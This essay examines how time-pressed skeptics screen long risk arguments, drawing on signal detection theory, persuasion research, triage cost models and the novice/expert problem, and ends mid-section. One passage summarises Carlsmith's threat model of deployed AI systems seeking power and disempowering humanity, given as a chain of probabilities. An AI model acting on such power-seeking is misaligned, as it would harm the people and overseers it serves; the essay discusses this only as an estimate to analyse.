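# How skeptical readers screen long technical arguments about risk, and whether their screening tracks the truth

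## What readers do with an argument they cannot check

Warnings about climate change, pandemics and artificial intelligence often reach the public as long technical risk arguments. These arguments use many steps and specialist knowledge to conclude that a serious harm is likely enough to act on. Few of the people who must respond to them can check them. Legislators, officials, journalists and most scientists from other fields rely on triage, which means deciding from quick signs, before checking any of the argument, whether it deserves careful reading. Triage matters most for skeptics, meaning readers who initially consider the claimed harm unlikely. The word doesn't imply that they are wrong or acting in bad faith. Psychologists have long studied how people make these judgments, and philosophers have asked how people should make them. It is harder to measure whether the judgments are correct.

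### Ten minutes and a hundred pages

A legislator's aide might have ten minutes to read a hundred-page report that warns of catastrophe. At 400 words a page and 240 words a minute, the full report takes nearly three hours to read, so the aide gets through six pages. If the argument's worst flaw is on a single page, an aide who picks six pages at random has a 6 percent chance of reading that page, and would still need the training to recognise the flaw. Reading is also the smaller part of checking, because someone has to follow the references and know which findings the report left out.

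Real offices work under similar conditions. Interviewees in *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* described hearings that cover 25 to 30 bills at a time, and a budget revision that arrives as thousands of pages with a deadline at the end of the month. When time is short, they rely more on lobbyists and party leaders. Even rapid reviews, which are evidence summaries that researchers produce quickly for busy policymakers, take a long time to read. *Assessing how information is packaged in rapid reviews for policy-makers* reported an average reading time of 42 minutes for their main text, and only about a quarter of them highlighted the information relevant to a decision.

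Scientific training in congressional offices helps, but less than one might hope. *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking* (Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary legislative staff with science and engineering fellows who spend a year in those offices. The fellows met fewer barriers in using science, but both groups used it more often to support policies the office had already settled on than to work out new ones, in nearly identical ratios.

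In ten minutes, the aide can look for cues, which are features a reader can judge without checking the argument, such as length, jargon, credentials or motive. Sheril Kirshenbaum, a scientist who has worked in the Senate, interviewed 30 senior congressional staffers for the *Issues in Science and Technology* essay *“R&D” Means Something Different on Capitol Hill* (2025). Nearly all ranked guidance from party leadership, committee staff and lobbyists above expertise from universities, think tanks and nonprofits. None would call a scientist first with a question about science. They relied on people they knew, or knew through someone else.

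Polish can count against a document. In *Communicating Program Outcomes to Encourage Policymaker Support for Evidence-Based State Tobacco Control*, a legislator and a lobbyist both thought a policy brief could look too expensive. The worry was that a group had taken money from services to pay for glossy paper.

Endorsements also work as cues. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes a campaign by the advocacy group ControlAI to get British parliamentarians to sign a statement on extinction risk from AI. The first supporters were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50 had signed, meetings became easier to arrange, partly because members saw colleagues they trusted getting involved. This is a campaigner's own account. The campaigners had also refined their explanation along the way, so the endorsements don't explain all of the improvement.

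Readers can also draw on their experience of the base rate, the share of comparable past claims that turned out true. One legislative assistant told Kirshenbaum that visitors arrive all day with a crisis for the office to address, and that "ninety-five percent of the time they're not telling the truth". That is one person's impression, and it lumps together every kind of emergency that lobbyists bring to the office. Still, an aide who believes it has a reason to doubt the hundred-page report before opening it, though the figure doesn't help the aide identify which visitors are telling the truth.

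### Persuasion, quality and truth

People often confuse whether an argument persuades its readers, whether it is a good argument, and whether its conclusion is true. Any one of these can be the case without the others.

Argument quality is how well supported the premises are and how strongly they would support the conclusion if true. Suppose an inspector finds deep cracks in a dam, cites reliable records in which nine in ten dams with such cracks failed within a decade, and concludes that this one will probably fail too. The argument is good, even though there is a one in ten chance that the dam will stand. A worthless argument can also have a true conclusion, as when a neighbour predicts the collapse because of a dream and the dam does collapse.

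An argument can persuade people even when the evidence is against it. Penn State's *Connecting researchers and legislators can lead to policies that reflect scientific evidence* describes DARE, an American school programme meant to keep children off drugs. Congressional funding for it rose past $10 million a year by 2002, although studies from the preceding decade had found that the original programme did not prevent drug use. The opposite failure is at least as relevant to risk arguments. A compelling case may be too complex for its audience to follow, and then its quality does not make it more persuasive.

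Research on persuasion has blurred the distinction between sound arguments and persuasive ones. In *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, O'Keefe points out that experimenters test messages on readers who think carefully, then label as "strong" the ones that produce mostly favourable thoughts. This makes it almost true by definition that strong arguments persuade careful readers. O'Keefe adds that the strong messages do look better on inspection, with more relevant evidence and less self-interested sources, so the most plausible interpretation is that careful readers respond to real merit. But the experiments cannot establish this without a standard of quality that is independent of readers' reactions.

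### Discrimination and threshold

A reader who triages arguments can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Signal detection theory, which has roots in the analysis of radar, names these four outcomes, and *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* sets them out. Here the "signal" is a good argument, which can still have a false conclusion.

| | Reader reads on | Reader dismisses |
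|---|---|---|
| Argument is sound | Hit | Miss |
| Argument is unsound | False alarm | Correct rejection |

In this table, "false alarm" means a reader's mistake of spending an afternoon on a bad argument, not a warning of a disaster that never comes.

Two separate traits of the reader determine how the outcomes fall. Discrimination is how well a reader's judgements separate sound arguments or true claims from unsound or false ones. The threshold is how much apparent merit a reader demands before accepting an argument or reading on. The usual measure of discrimination, which *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains for the case of vision, is

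d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of sound arguments that the reader reads, F is the share of unsound ones that the reader reads, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A reader who picks up sound and unsound arguments at the same rate has a d′ of zero, whatever that rate is.

A hypothetical example shows why the two traits need separate names. Over a year, three aides receive 200 risk arguments, 20 of which are sound.

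| Aide | Sound arguments read (of 20) | Unsound arguments read (of 180) | Dismissed (of 200) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 15 | 5 | 180 | about 2.6 |
| Ben | 2 | 18 | 180 | 0 |
| Clara | 16 | 144 | 40 | 0 |

Anna is very strict and is good at telling sound arguments from bad ones. Clara is very open and reads four-fifths of all arguments, whether sound or bad. Ben dismisses exactly as many arguments as Anna, but he selects no better than chance. The complaint that skeptics dismiss nearly everything they see is true of both Anna and Ben, so it cannot establish whether a skeptic's dismissals track the quality of the arguments. Clara's openness helps her little, because she finds only one more sound argument than Anna and reads 139 more bad ones.

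Counting correct verdicts does not settle the matter either, because a reader who rejects most arguments will score well when few of them are sound. Ben judges 164 of the 200 arguments correctly, or 82 percent, simply because most are bad and he rejects most of them. An aide who rejected all 200 without reading them would score 90 percent. *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition* (2026) raises the same problem for surveys that ask people to sort true statements from false ones, where a respondent who believes everything can get the same score as one who believes nothing.

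A reader can also move the threshold without getting any better or worse at telling arguments apart. Observers in detection tasks shift theirs when the payoffs change, and an aide who worries more about missing a catastrophe than about wasting an afternoon has a reason to lower the threshold. Lowering it produces more hits but also more false alarms. How far to lower it is a question for numerical models of triage.

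So far each aide applies one threshold to everything. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) identify a further factor, myside bias, which is a tendency to accept information that fits one's views and reject information that does not. An aide with this bias accepts a thin report that suits the party and demands proof of a solid one that embarrasses it. The Templeton Foundation's *Gullibility's Mirror Image*, which summarises work from the same group, reports that people distinguish true information from false rather well, and that their bias leads them to doubt truths more often than to believe falsehoods. If that held for risk arguments, misses would be the error to worry about. But research on misinformation mostly uses news items that a person can read quickly, and the finding may not hold for a hundred pages of modelling.

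### Two routes to a verdict

Social psychology's standard account of when people rely on cues comes from *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986), which proposed that a message can change minds by two routes. People take the central route when they think through the arguments and relate them to what they already know, and the peripheral route when they respond to a simple cue instead. These routes are the ends of a continuum, and most readers fall in between. People need both motivation and ability to think through the arguments, and cues have more influence when either is missing. Opinions formed by the central route should last longer, stand up better to counterarguments and predict behaviour better.

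The aide with ten minutes may well be motivated to assess a report that predicts catastrophe, because the subject is important. But the aide lacks ability, which in this model covers background knowledge, freedom from distraction and whether the text is understandable. Petty and Cacioppo state explicitly that a motivated person who lacks ability may have to rely on cues such as the credibility of the source. Emphasizing to aides how much is at stake will therefore not, by itself, get them to judge the argument on its merits.

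A reader who takes the peripheral route may still think hard, but about something other than the argument itself. Petty and Cacioppo compare such a reader to a student who has not studied for a multiple-choice exam and relies on lore about exams, such as that "a" is seldom the right answer. An aide who reasons carefully about who paid for a report, and whether its authors are arguing against their own interests, is in the same position.

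Shelly Chaiken made a similar distinction in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980), between systematic processing, which works through the content, and heuristic processing, which applies rules of thumb. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, list rules such as "experts know best", "consensus implies correctness" and "argument length equals argument strength". People prefer heuristic processing, which takes less effort, and turn to systematic processing only if heuristics leave them less confident than they want to be. Chaiken calls this desired level of confidence the "sufficiency threshold". It determines how much work a reader puts in, so it differs from the threshold discussed above, which is how much merit the reader demands.

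Chaiken and Ledgerwood also describe how people pick the rule that suits them. Someone with a position to defend may invoke "experts know best" when the expert agrees and a rule about not trusting outsiders when the expert disagrees, usually without realizing it. This is one way myside bias could enter triage even when every cue is sensible.

In Petty and Cacioppo's model, cues matter less as people examine the arguments more closely, while Chaiken's model also allows the influence of cues and arguments to add up. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) raise a more basic objection in *Persuasion by a Single Route*. They hold that there is only one process, in which a speaker's credentials and reasons both serve as evidence for a conclusion. The dispute matters little for triage, since all parties agree that people who cannot work through an argument give more weight to whatever they can judge easily.

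O'Keefe argues that relying on cues such as credibility or consensus is often rational, because attention is limited and every procedure for judging arguments is fallible, even the careful ones. The two-route research describes what leads a reader to take one route or the other. As O'Keefe says, when a reader should take each route is a separate question, and the experiments were not designed to answer it.

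Overloaded readers may reject an argument by default. *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) summarises a broad review by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier of how people assess what others tell them. People check a message against what they already believe, and consider the source's access to the facts, past performance and incentives. On Mercier's account, when they are too tired or distracted to do this properly, they become more stubborn rather than more gullible. If so, a tired skeptic would reject a long, difficult report by default, whatever its merits.

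### What would show that triage tracks truth

To test whether readers' screening tracks the truth, an investigator needs a set of arguments or claims whose soundness or truth someone has established independently of the readers. The readers judge them from cues alone, without seeing the answers. The investigator then checks every verdict, including the dismissals, because calculating a hit rate requires counting the sound arguments or true claims that readers rejected.

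Offices rarely take that last step. The legislative assistant who estimated that 95 percent of claimed crises were untrue presumably looked into some and turned many away. If one of those turned away was real but did its harm where the assistant didn't see it, the assistant would have counted it in the 95 percent.

Even a diligent investigator cannot yet check whether an argument about an unresolved risk reaches a true conclusion. The investigator can still study the argument's soundness, by having specialists go through it line by line or by planting a flaw and seeing who notices. The same difficulty affects the novice/expert problem, which Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, framed as how someone without expertise can tell which of several rival experts to trust. One of Goldman's answers is to look at the experts' track records, which works because, as Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo note, outsiders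 can come to see over time whether an expert's statements were true. But an expert who warns of something in 2060 has no track record on that question yet.

Risk arguments are also hard to check because most serious ones conclude only that a harm has some probability. If that probability really is 10 percent, the harm will fail to occur about nine times out of ten, so its absence doesn't show that the estimate was wrong. Scoring such estimates requires many comparable cases, but there are few for catastrophes, and skeptics and believers disagree about which past warnings count as comparable. A warning that people heed may also prevent the harm it predicted, leaving the same record as a groundless warning.

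Researchers mostly work with stand-ins for long risk arguments, such as short claims with known answers or old warnings whose predicted dates have passed. A reader who does well on short claims has shown skill at judging something they can hold in mind all at once, and a hundred-page argument is too long for that.

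## When it is rational to reject an argument unread

Reading a hundred-page argument carefully takes more time than most offices can spare, so refusing to open one can be sensible. Whether it is depends on how many such arguments are sound, how well the available cues pick them out, how long a careful reading takes and how bad the harm would be. Nobody has measured all of these for risk arguments, but invented figures are enough to work out when refusing is rational and when it isn't.

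### A thousand warnings

Suppose an office receives 1,000 long arguments about risk, of which 20, or 2 percent, are sound. The office screens them using a cue, such as the author's credentials, that passes 80 percent of sound arguments and 20 percent of unsound ones. Sixteen sound arguments pass, along with 196 of the 980 unsound ones, so 16 of the 212 that pass are sound, or 7.5 percent. Of the 788 that fail, four are sound, or about 0.5 percent.

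This cue is useful because an argument that passes is about 15 times as likely to be sound as one that fails. But more than nine in ten arguments that pass are still unsound, because so few arguments are sound to begin with. So a skeptic would be right to call an impressive-looking argument probably wrong without reading it.

The base rate matters as much as the cue. If 20 percent of the arguments were sound instead of 2 percent, half of those that passed would be sound. Two readers can therefore use the same cue equally well and disagree about nearly every warning, because they differ on how often past alarms were false.

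The 0.5 percent is the chance that a dismissed argument is sound. The disaster itself is about as likely as it was before the reader received the argument.

### What reading costs and what it can save

A low chance of soundness justifies dismissal only if reading costs more than it can be expected to save. Suppose a specialist charges $10,000 to check an argument properly and always reaches the right verdict. Each sound argument establishes a 10 percent chance of a disaster that would cost $1 billion, and a precaution costing $200,000 would remove one-hundredth of that risk. The precaution saves $1 million on average, so finding a sound argument is worth $800,000. Reading pays when

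chance that the argument is sound × value of finding a sound one > cost of reading

With these figures, the two sides are equal at a chance of 1.25 percent. Arguments that pass the cue are well above that, and arguments that fail it are well below. The office should read the first group and leave the second unread, even though the second probably contains four sound warnings.

If the disaster would cost $10 billion and the other assumptions stay the same, finding a sound argument is worth $9.8 million, the break-even chance falls to about 0.1 percent, and the best policy changes.

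| Policy | Net gain if the disaster costs $1 billion | Net gain if it costs $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Read nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Read the 212 that pass the cue | $10.7 million | $154.7 million |
| Read all 1,000 | $6.0 million | $186.0 million |

The office should read arguments that fail the cue only if the harm at stake exceeds about $2.2 billion. Above that, it should read them even though 196 out of every 197 are unsound.

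A cheap second check can be worthwhile even when a full reading is not. Suppose the office takes the 788 arguments that failed the first cue and applies another that is equally good and independent of it. About 160 pass, of which three are sound. The chance that a passing argument is sound is then back to 2 percent, which is above the break-even point for the $1 billion disaster. The second check is worth doing if it costs less than about $1,200 an argument.

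The weak point of this reasoning is that the reader usually learns the size of the harm from the argument itself. An author can easily add a zero to the predicted losses, and a reader who mechanically multiplies probability by harm will give most attention to the most extravagant claims. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger makes a threat so vast that it seems to deserve attention however unlikely it is. The problem disappears if warnings of $10 billion disasters are only a tenth as likely to be sound as warnings of $1 billion disasters, because the lower probability then roughly cancels out the larger harm. That may be true of some kinds of warning, but the reader needs a reason to believe it other than the size of the claim.

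### How probability falls along a chain

The number of steps in an argument gives a skeptic another reason for doubt, if every step must hold for the conclusion to follow. The probability of the whole chain is then the product of the probabilities of its steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

If an argument has six steps and each is 90 percent likely to be true given the earlier ones, the chance that all six are true is 53 percent. At 80 percent per step, it is 26 percent, so an author can be confident of every step and still have a conclusion that is more likely false than true. But these chances are not low enough to make the danger negligible. The typical step has to be below 46 percent to bring a six-step argument below 1 percent, and even a 1 percent chance of a great disaster may be worth acting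 on.

The best-known example in the AI debate is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith split the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The report concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research or strategy, and that make plans and understand how gaining power would help them.

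| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
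| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces what humanity's future could be worth | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith put little trust in the overall estimate. Low and high estimates for the premises gave results from about 1 to about 40 percent, and Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on mood and which considerations came to mind. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the central estimate to more than 10 percent.

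When the probabilities of several premises are multiplied, two people who nearly agree on each premise could still get results that differ by a factor of two. For example, raising the 65s to 75 percent, the 80 to 92 and the 40s to 46 doubles the total, to 10.4 percent.

### Does splitting a claim understate it?

Multiplying the probabilities of steps can also make a likely event look unlikely. Yudkowsky gives an example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave each a 50 percent chance, and arrived at about 2 percent overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

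Yudkowsky argues that three mistakes lead people to underestimate an outcome's probability when they break it into stages. They estimate later stages without fully imagining that the earlier ones succeeded. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely.

The first mistake can make an estimate about a fifth of what it should be. Suppose a candidate has a 10 percent chance of being strong and a 90 percent chance of being weak. A strong candidate passes each stage with probability 0.95, and a weak one with probability 0.45. The chance of passing any one stage, considered separately, is 50 percent, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6 percent. The correct chance of passing all six is 8 percent, because a candidate who keeps passing is probably strong. After four passes, the chance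 of passing the last two is 68 percent.

The same may apply to Carlsmith's fifth premise. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of unintended damage, whatever had defeated the earlier safeguards might well defeat the rest. Carlsmith knew of this danger and the other two, and as a check he repeats the estimate with only three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again gets about 5 percent. He admits the check is weak, because someone used to thinking in six premises will tend to choose figures for three that agree with their earlier estimate.

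Other routes to the same harm can raise the total risk considerably. If three independent routes each have a 5 percent chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 14 percent. Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises therefore gives a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI systems, since developers might build such systems out of curiosity, without the strong incentives described in the second premise. But Carlsmith would add only a percentage point or two for these routes, and would worry much less if any of the premises proved false. Anyone who wants to add more has to describe the other routes and estimate their probabilities.

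Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the chance that cryonics would work was Yudkowsky's prime example of the fallacy, defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Kaufman's figures already assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded, and the alternative routes seemed too unlikely to matter. Kaufman conceded that the first version of the estimate had so many categories of "other" failure that together they came to 75 percent. But Kaufman pointed out that businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates at each step, which works better than guessing the total. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters multiplied probabilities in this way all the time, though forecasters can also be wary of long speculative chains.

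In Kaufman's business example, the company can measure each step on thousands of visitors, but the probabilities of the steps towards an unprecedented catastrophe are guesses. So the result depends heavily on which outcome the author splits into steps. An author who gives 0.8 to each of six things that must all go wrong arrives at a 26 percent chance of catastrophe, but one who gives 0.8 to each of six things that must all go right arrives at 74 percent.

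Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps is valid, and the evidence that people who do this usually get too low a figure consists of a few examples. A skeptic has good reason to ask whether the later probabilities are conditional on the earlier steps, and how the result changes if the author splits the question differently. The number of steps alone is a poor cue, because every argument about the future has many, and a reader who marks arguments down for visible steps will favour authors who leave theirs out.

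### Limiting the weight of any one argument

Some readers accept every step of an argument and still decline to act on it. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defended this habit in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person makes a best guess at each question, combines the guesses in one model and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, a person looks at a decision from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limits how much any uncertain perspective can count.

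Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that researches space colonisation. A sequence thinker might cut the estimated value of the space charity by 95 percent because the calculation is speculative, then by 75, 80 and 95 percent for other weaknesses. Together these cuts divide the estimate by 8,000, but the space charity still has the higher estimate if the imagined future is large enough. A cluster thinker counts the calculation as one uncertain point in the space charity's favour, weighs it against several firmer points for vaccination, and chooses vaccination.

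Karnofsky's case for cluster thinking is based on how long calculations go wrong. The economist Robin Hanson listed ten conditions for cryonics to be worth buying and gave each a probability between 50 and 80 percent. If the true probability of one condition is one in 100,000, or if Hanson left out a condition that unlikely, his answer is useless. Karnofsky also asks the reader to imagine being drunk and finding a persuasive argument for jumping from a height. A firm limit on what any strange argument can justify might help, but adjusting the numbers won't, because the same impaired mind has to choose the adjustments.

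But limiting how much an argument can count also limits how much the size of the harm can count, and in the triage model the size of the harm made unlikely arguments worth reading. Robert Wiblin raised this problem in the comments on the essay, suggesting that cluster thinking may fail less often but that its failures will be concentrated in the cases that matter most. Nick Beckstead added that an uncertain argument that some action could cause a nuclear meltdown should be able to outweigh several firm points about manners and company policy. Karnofsky disagreed with Wiblin, replying that even an ideal reasoner might sensibly refuse to react when a speculative number grows.

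Both sides have a point, because the examples differ. We know roughly how bad a nuclear meltdown would be, and only its probability is in doubt. The value of colonising space is itself a guess, and raising the estimate doesn't make it better supported. Limiting how much weight the size of a claimed harm gets makes sense when that size is as speculative as the rest of the argument. But if the size is well established, the limit leads readers to underweight the fact they most need to consider.

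In the GiveWell essay, Karnofsky also lists ideas that he mistakenly resisted at first because they seemed to rest on naive chains of logic, and later came to regard as extremely important. They include some people's views about which global catastrophes are most worrying. He changed his mind after learning how much work others had put into checking the assumptions. Someone who wants to persuade a cluster thinker should therefore offer independent support for the conclusion, since showing that nobody has found a flaw will not be enough.

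### Arguments that convince too easily

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander distrusts good arguments because of his own experience as a reader. In Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and finding the case obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and the rebuttals to the rebuttals too. This ended only when he read other cranks, who were just as convincing and contradicted one another. They could not all be right, so being convinced was evidently no guide to the truth in this field. He decided to trust professors of archaeology and ignore clever arguments against them.

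Alexander calls this the correct response under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If a reader finds unsound arguments convincing as often as sound ones, being convinced should not change how likely they think the conclusion is. Such a reader has zero discrimination, as defined earlier.

The triage model assumed a specialist who always recognises an unsound argument. With a $10 billion disaster, the 788 arguments that failed the cue were worth reading, because the four sound ones among them were worth $39 million. Suppose instead that the office does its own reading, at the same cost, and mistakes a quarter of the unsound arguments for sound ones, buying the $200,000 precaution each time. It would then also spend $39 million on needless precautions, and after the cost of reading it would lose money. A reader who is easily fooled should therefore dismiss more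 arguments than one who is not, even if both care equally about the harm.

The policy protects whatever the reader already believed, which may be false. A law student who had researched how convincing the legal and scientific arguments for eugenics had seemed brought up *Buck v. Bell* in a comment on the essay. In that case the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation, with only Justice Pierce Butler dissenting. Ignoring clever arguments would have helped someone who already thought sterilisation was wrong, but someone who deferred to prestigious opinion would have supported it. Alexander concedes that only people who take strange arguments seriously can discover that something basic is wrong.

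That concession matters for warnings about new risks, because somebody has to be the first to take a correct one seriously. This is less of a problem when people divide the work. Alexander argues that doctors can reasonably ignore exciting new studies because medicine has institutions to sift them. An aide can likewise ignore a technical warning with little risk if some competent body will read it, but if no such body exists, the warning might go unread.

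### Flaws that nobody can find

Alexander's policy is about arguments whose conclusions might be true. The philosopher Jeremy Fantl goes further in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018) and holds that a person can sometimes know an argument is misleading while finding every step compelling. For example, an algebra trick seems to prove that 1 equals 2. A pupil who can't spot the hidden division by zero still knows the proof is wrong, and doesn't have to suspend belief in arithmetic until someone finds the mistake.

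Fantl argues that a lack of expertise can make this kind of knowledge easier to keep. A specialist who searches a technical argument and finds no flaw has some evidence that there is none, but an amateur who finds no flaw has hardly any, because the amateur would probably have missed one anyway. Fantl concludes that people should not engage open-mindedly with arguments they know to be misleading, since that means being willing to lose confidence, and that sometimes they should not engage with them at all.

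Other philosophers have resisted this view. Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, questions whether being an amateur makes it easier to retain knowledge while dismissing counterarguments. Someone who can't judge an argument may also be badly placed to know that its conclusion is false. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, argues that engaging with arguments one knows to be misleading can be fruitful even for someone who doesn't intend to change their mind.

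An older puzzle is Saul Kripke's dogmatism paradox. If people know that something is true, then any evidence against it is misleading, because it points towards a falsehood. It seems reasonable to disregard evidence that they know is misleading. So anyone who knows something may disregard all future evidence against it. This conclusion is absurd, but it is hard to say which step is wrong.

Gilbert Harman, who put the puzzle into print in 1973, answered that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Someone may know today that a bridge is safe but lose that knowledge after seeing an engineer's photographs of fresh cracks, and then they can't dismiss the photographs as misleading. Harman's answer helps less when someone refuses to read an argument, because an unread argument can't change what they know.

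The paradox has little force for a reader who thinks in probabilities. Someone who is 98 percent sure that a harm won't happen can expect most arguments predicting it to be misleading, but not all of them. In the triage model, the reader weighs the remaining 2 percent against the effort of reading. Fantl's permission to dismiss applies to people who know that a conclusion is false, as the pupil does. Few skeptics know that a future harm won't happen, and even fewer know that the conclusion is false when it gives the harm only a 5 percent chance.

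### Checking one part of the case

A reader who can't check a whole argument can still check part of it. The economists Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, worked out how to do this with the fewest mistakes. In their model, a speaker wants a listener to grant a request. Whether the request is justified depends on two facts that only the speaker knows, and the listener can verify at most one of them. The listener expects the speaker to say whatever is most likely to succeed, and so needs a rule that works well even against a speaker who exploits it.

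In one of their examples, an employer has time to interview only one of an applicant's two previous employers. Suppose performance in each job is a score between 0 and 1, all combinations are equally likely, and the employer wants applicants whose scores add up to at least 1. If the employer always checks the first job and demands a score of at least one-half, a quarter of the decisions are wrong. If the applicant chooses which job is checked and the employer demands a score of at least two-thirds, a sixth are wrong, and no rule does better. Letting the speaker pick the best evidence can therefore reduce errors, provided the listener sets a higher standard for it.

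Random checks work better in other cases, such as when a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other and the judge can question only one. Letting the lawyer pick the strongest evidence helps little, because neither testimony alone reveals a contradiction. The judge should ask the lawyer what both witnesses said, toss a coin to choose which one to question, and accept the claim only if that witness confirms the lawyer's account.

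No rule can remove all the mistakes when the listener can check only one step. Imagine three speakers who each claim that both steps of their argument hold. One is right, one has a flaw only in the first step, and one has a flaw only in the second. A listener who checks one step will accept the speaker whose flaw is in the other, and a listener who rejects the claim unchecked will be wrong about the speaker whose steps both hold. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, under any rule, the chances of a mistake about these three speakers add up to at least one.

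A reader who checks only one step of an argument can still choose whether to risk rejecting sound arguments or accepting unsound ones. Suppose that 2 percent of two-step arguments are sound, 88 percent have a flaw only in the first step and 10 percent have a flaw only in the second. A reader who rejects every argument is wrong 2 percent of the time. One who checks a random step, and accepts the argument if that step holds up, is wrong 49 percent of the time, because half the unsound arguments get through. One who always checks the first step is wrong 10 percent of the time. If all mistakes are equally bad, the reader should reject every argument unread.

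Glazer and Rubinstein note that their results still hold if some mistakes are worse than others. In this example, once missing a sound warning is more than five times as bad as accepting an unsound one, the best rule is always to check the first step. Checking a random step beats rejecting everything only once a miss is about 25 times as bad. A reader with time for one check should therefore choose, from the steps the conclusion depends on, the one most likely to fail.

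Real documents differ from the model in two ways. In the model the two facts are fixed, but people writing a report can polish whatever they expect readers to check, which is usually the summary. So the reader should choose what to check only after the report is written, and should choose unpredictably. Real arguments also have far more than two parts. Checking six random pages out of a hundred will usually miss a flaw confined to one page, but if ten pages contain errors, it will catch at least one of them 48 percent of the time. Spot checks are therefore much better at exposing careless work than at finding the one mistake that ruins a careful argument. To find that mistake, a reader has to know which step to suspect, and a reader who doesn't know the subject will need to learn that from someone who does.

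## How outsiders can judge experts

A reader who asks an expert where an argument is weak must first choose the expert, and well-qualified people disagree on most disputed risks. Choosing between them is called the novice/expert problem. The philosopher John Hardwig held that a layperson who relies on an expert necessarily does so blindly. Goldman thought laypeople could do better, and listed five kinds of evidence they might use to choose between two rivals: each rival's arguments, number of supporters among other experts, competence as judged by other experts (including credentials), interests and biases, and track record.

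### What a novice can learn from arguments and records

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if outsiders can't check it and exoteric if they can. Most premises in a technical argument are esoteric, and an outsider also struggles to judge how strongly they support the conclusion. But an outsider can watch how the experts argue. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never rebuts anything, the first probably knows more. Goldman regards quick, smooth answers as a much weaker sign, because debaters can practise them and lawyers can coach witnesses to give them.

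Outsiders can judge experts by their track records because some claims that only specialists can assess today can later be checked by anyone. Only a specialist can now say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. Goldman thinks a record of such successes may be the best evidence a novice can get. It also gives novices a reason to trust people whom a proven expert has trained or vouches for. For an unprecedented catastrophe, no expert has a proven record on which to base that trust.

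### Why a second opinion may add nothing

Counting heads looks like the easiest of the five methods, and Goldman shows what is wrong with it. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20 percent chance of being true. An expert who accepts 80 percent of true claims of this kind, and 20 percent of false ones, accepts it. By Bayes' rule the reader's estimate should rise to 50 percent. Now a second expert agrees. How much that adds depends on a ratio:

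P(second agrees, given that the first accepts and the claim is true) ÷ P(second agrees, given that the first accepts and the claim is false)

| How the second expert decides | Chance of agreeing if the claim is true | Chance of agreeing if it is false | Reader's estimate after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigates separately, with the same skill | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Looks for flaws in the first expert's reasoning | 90% | 60% | 60% |
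| Follows the first expert 70% of the time, true or false | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Always follows the first expert | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The devoted follower in the last row is as reliable as the first expert, but the follower's agreement adds no evidence. A thousand such followers would leave the estimate at 50 percent, while three experts who investigated separately would raise it to 94 percent. A small group of independent experts can therefore outweigh a large group of followers. Goldman gives the example that creationists would not become more credible by outnumbering evolutionary biologists if creationists depend more heavily on their leaders' opinions than the biologists do.

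The same problem affects credentials. Examiners give degrees to people who have mastered the methods and beliefs the examiners accept, so a doctorate is partly another form of agreement. Petitions are affected too. When British parliamentarians signed the statement on AI extinction risk partly because trusted colleagues had signed, the later signatures gave outsiders less evidence than the early ones.

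A reader should treat a second expert's agreement as further evidence only if there is some reason to think that expert would have noticed if the first was wrong. It is a good reason if the second expert ran separate experiments or has a record of criticising the first expert's work. A shared employer or teacher is a reason to doubt that the second expert would have noticed, though people who learned from the same teacher can still check each other.

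### Anderson's checklist

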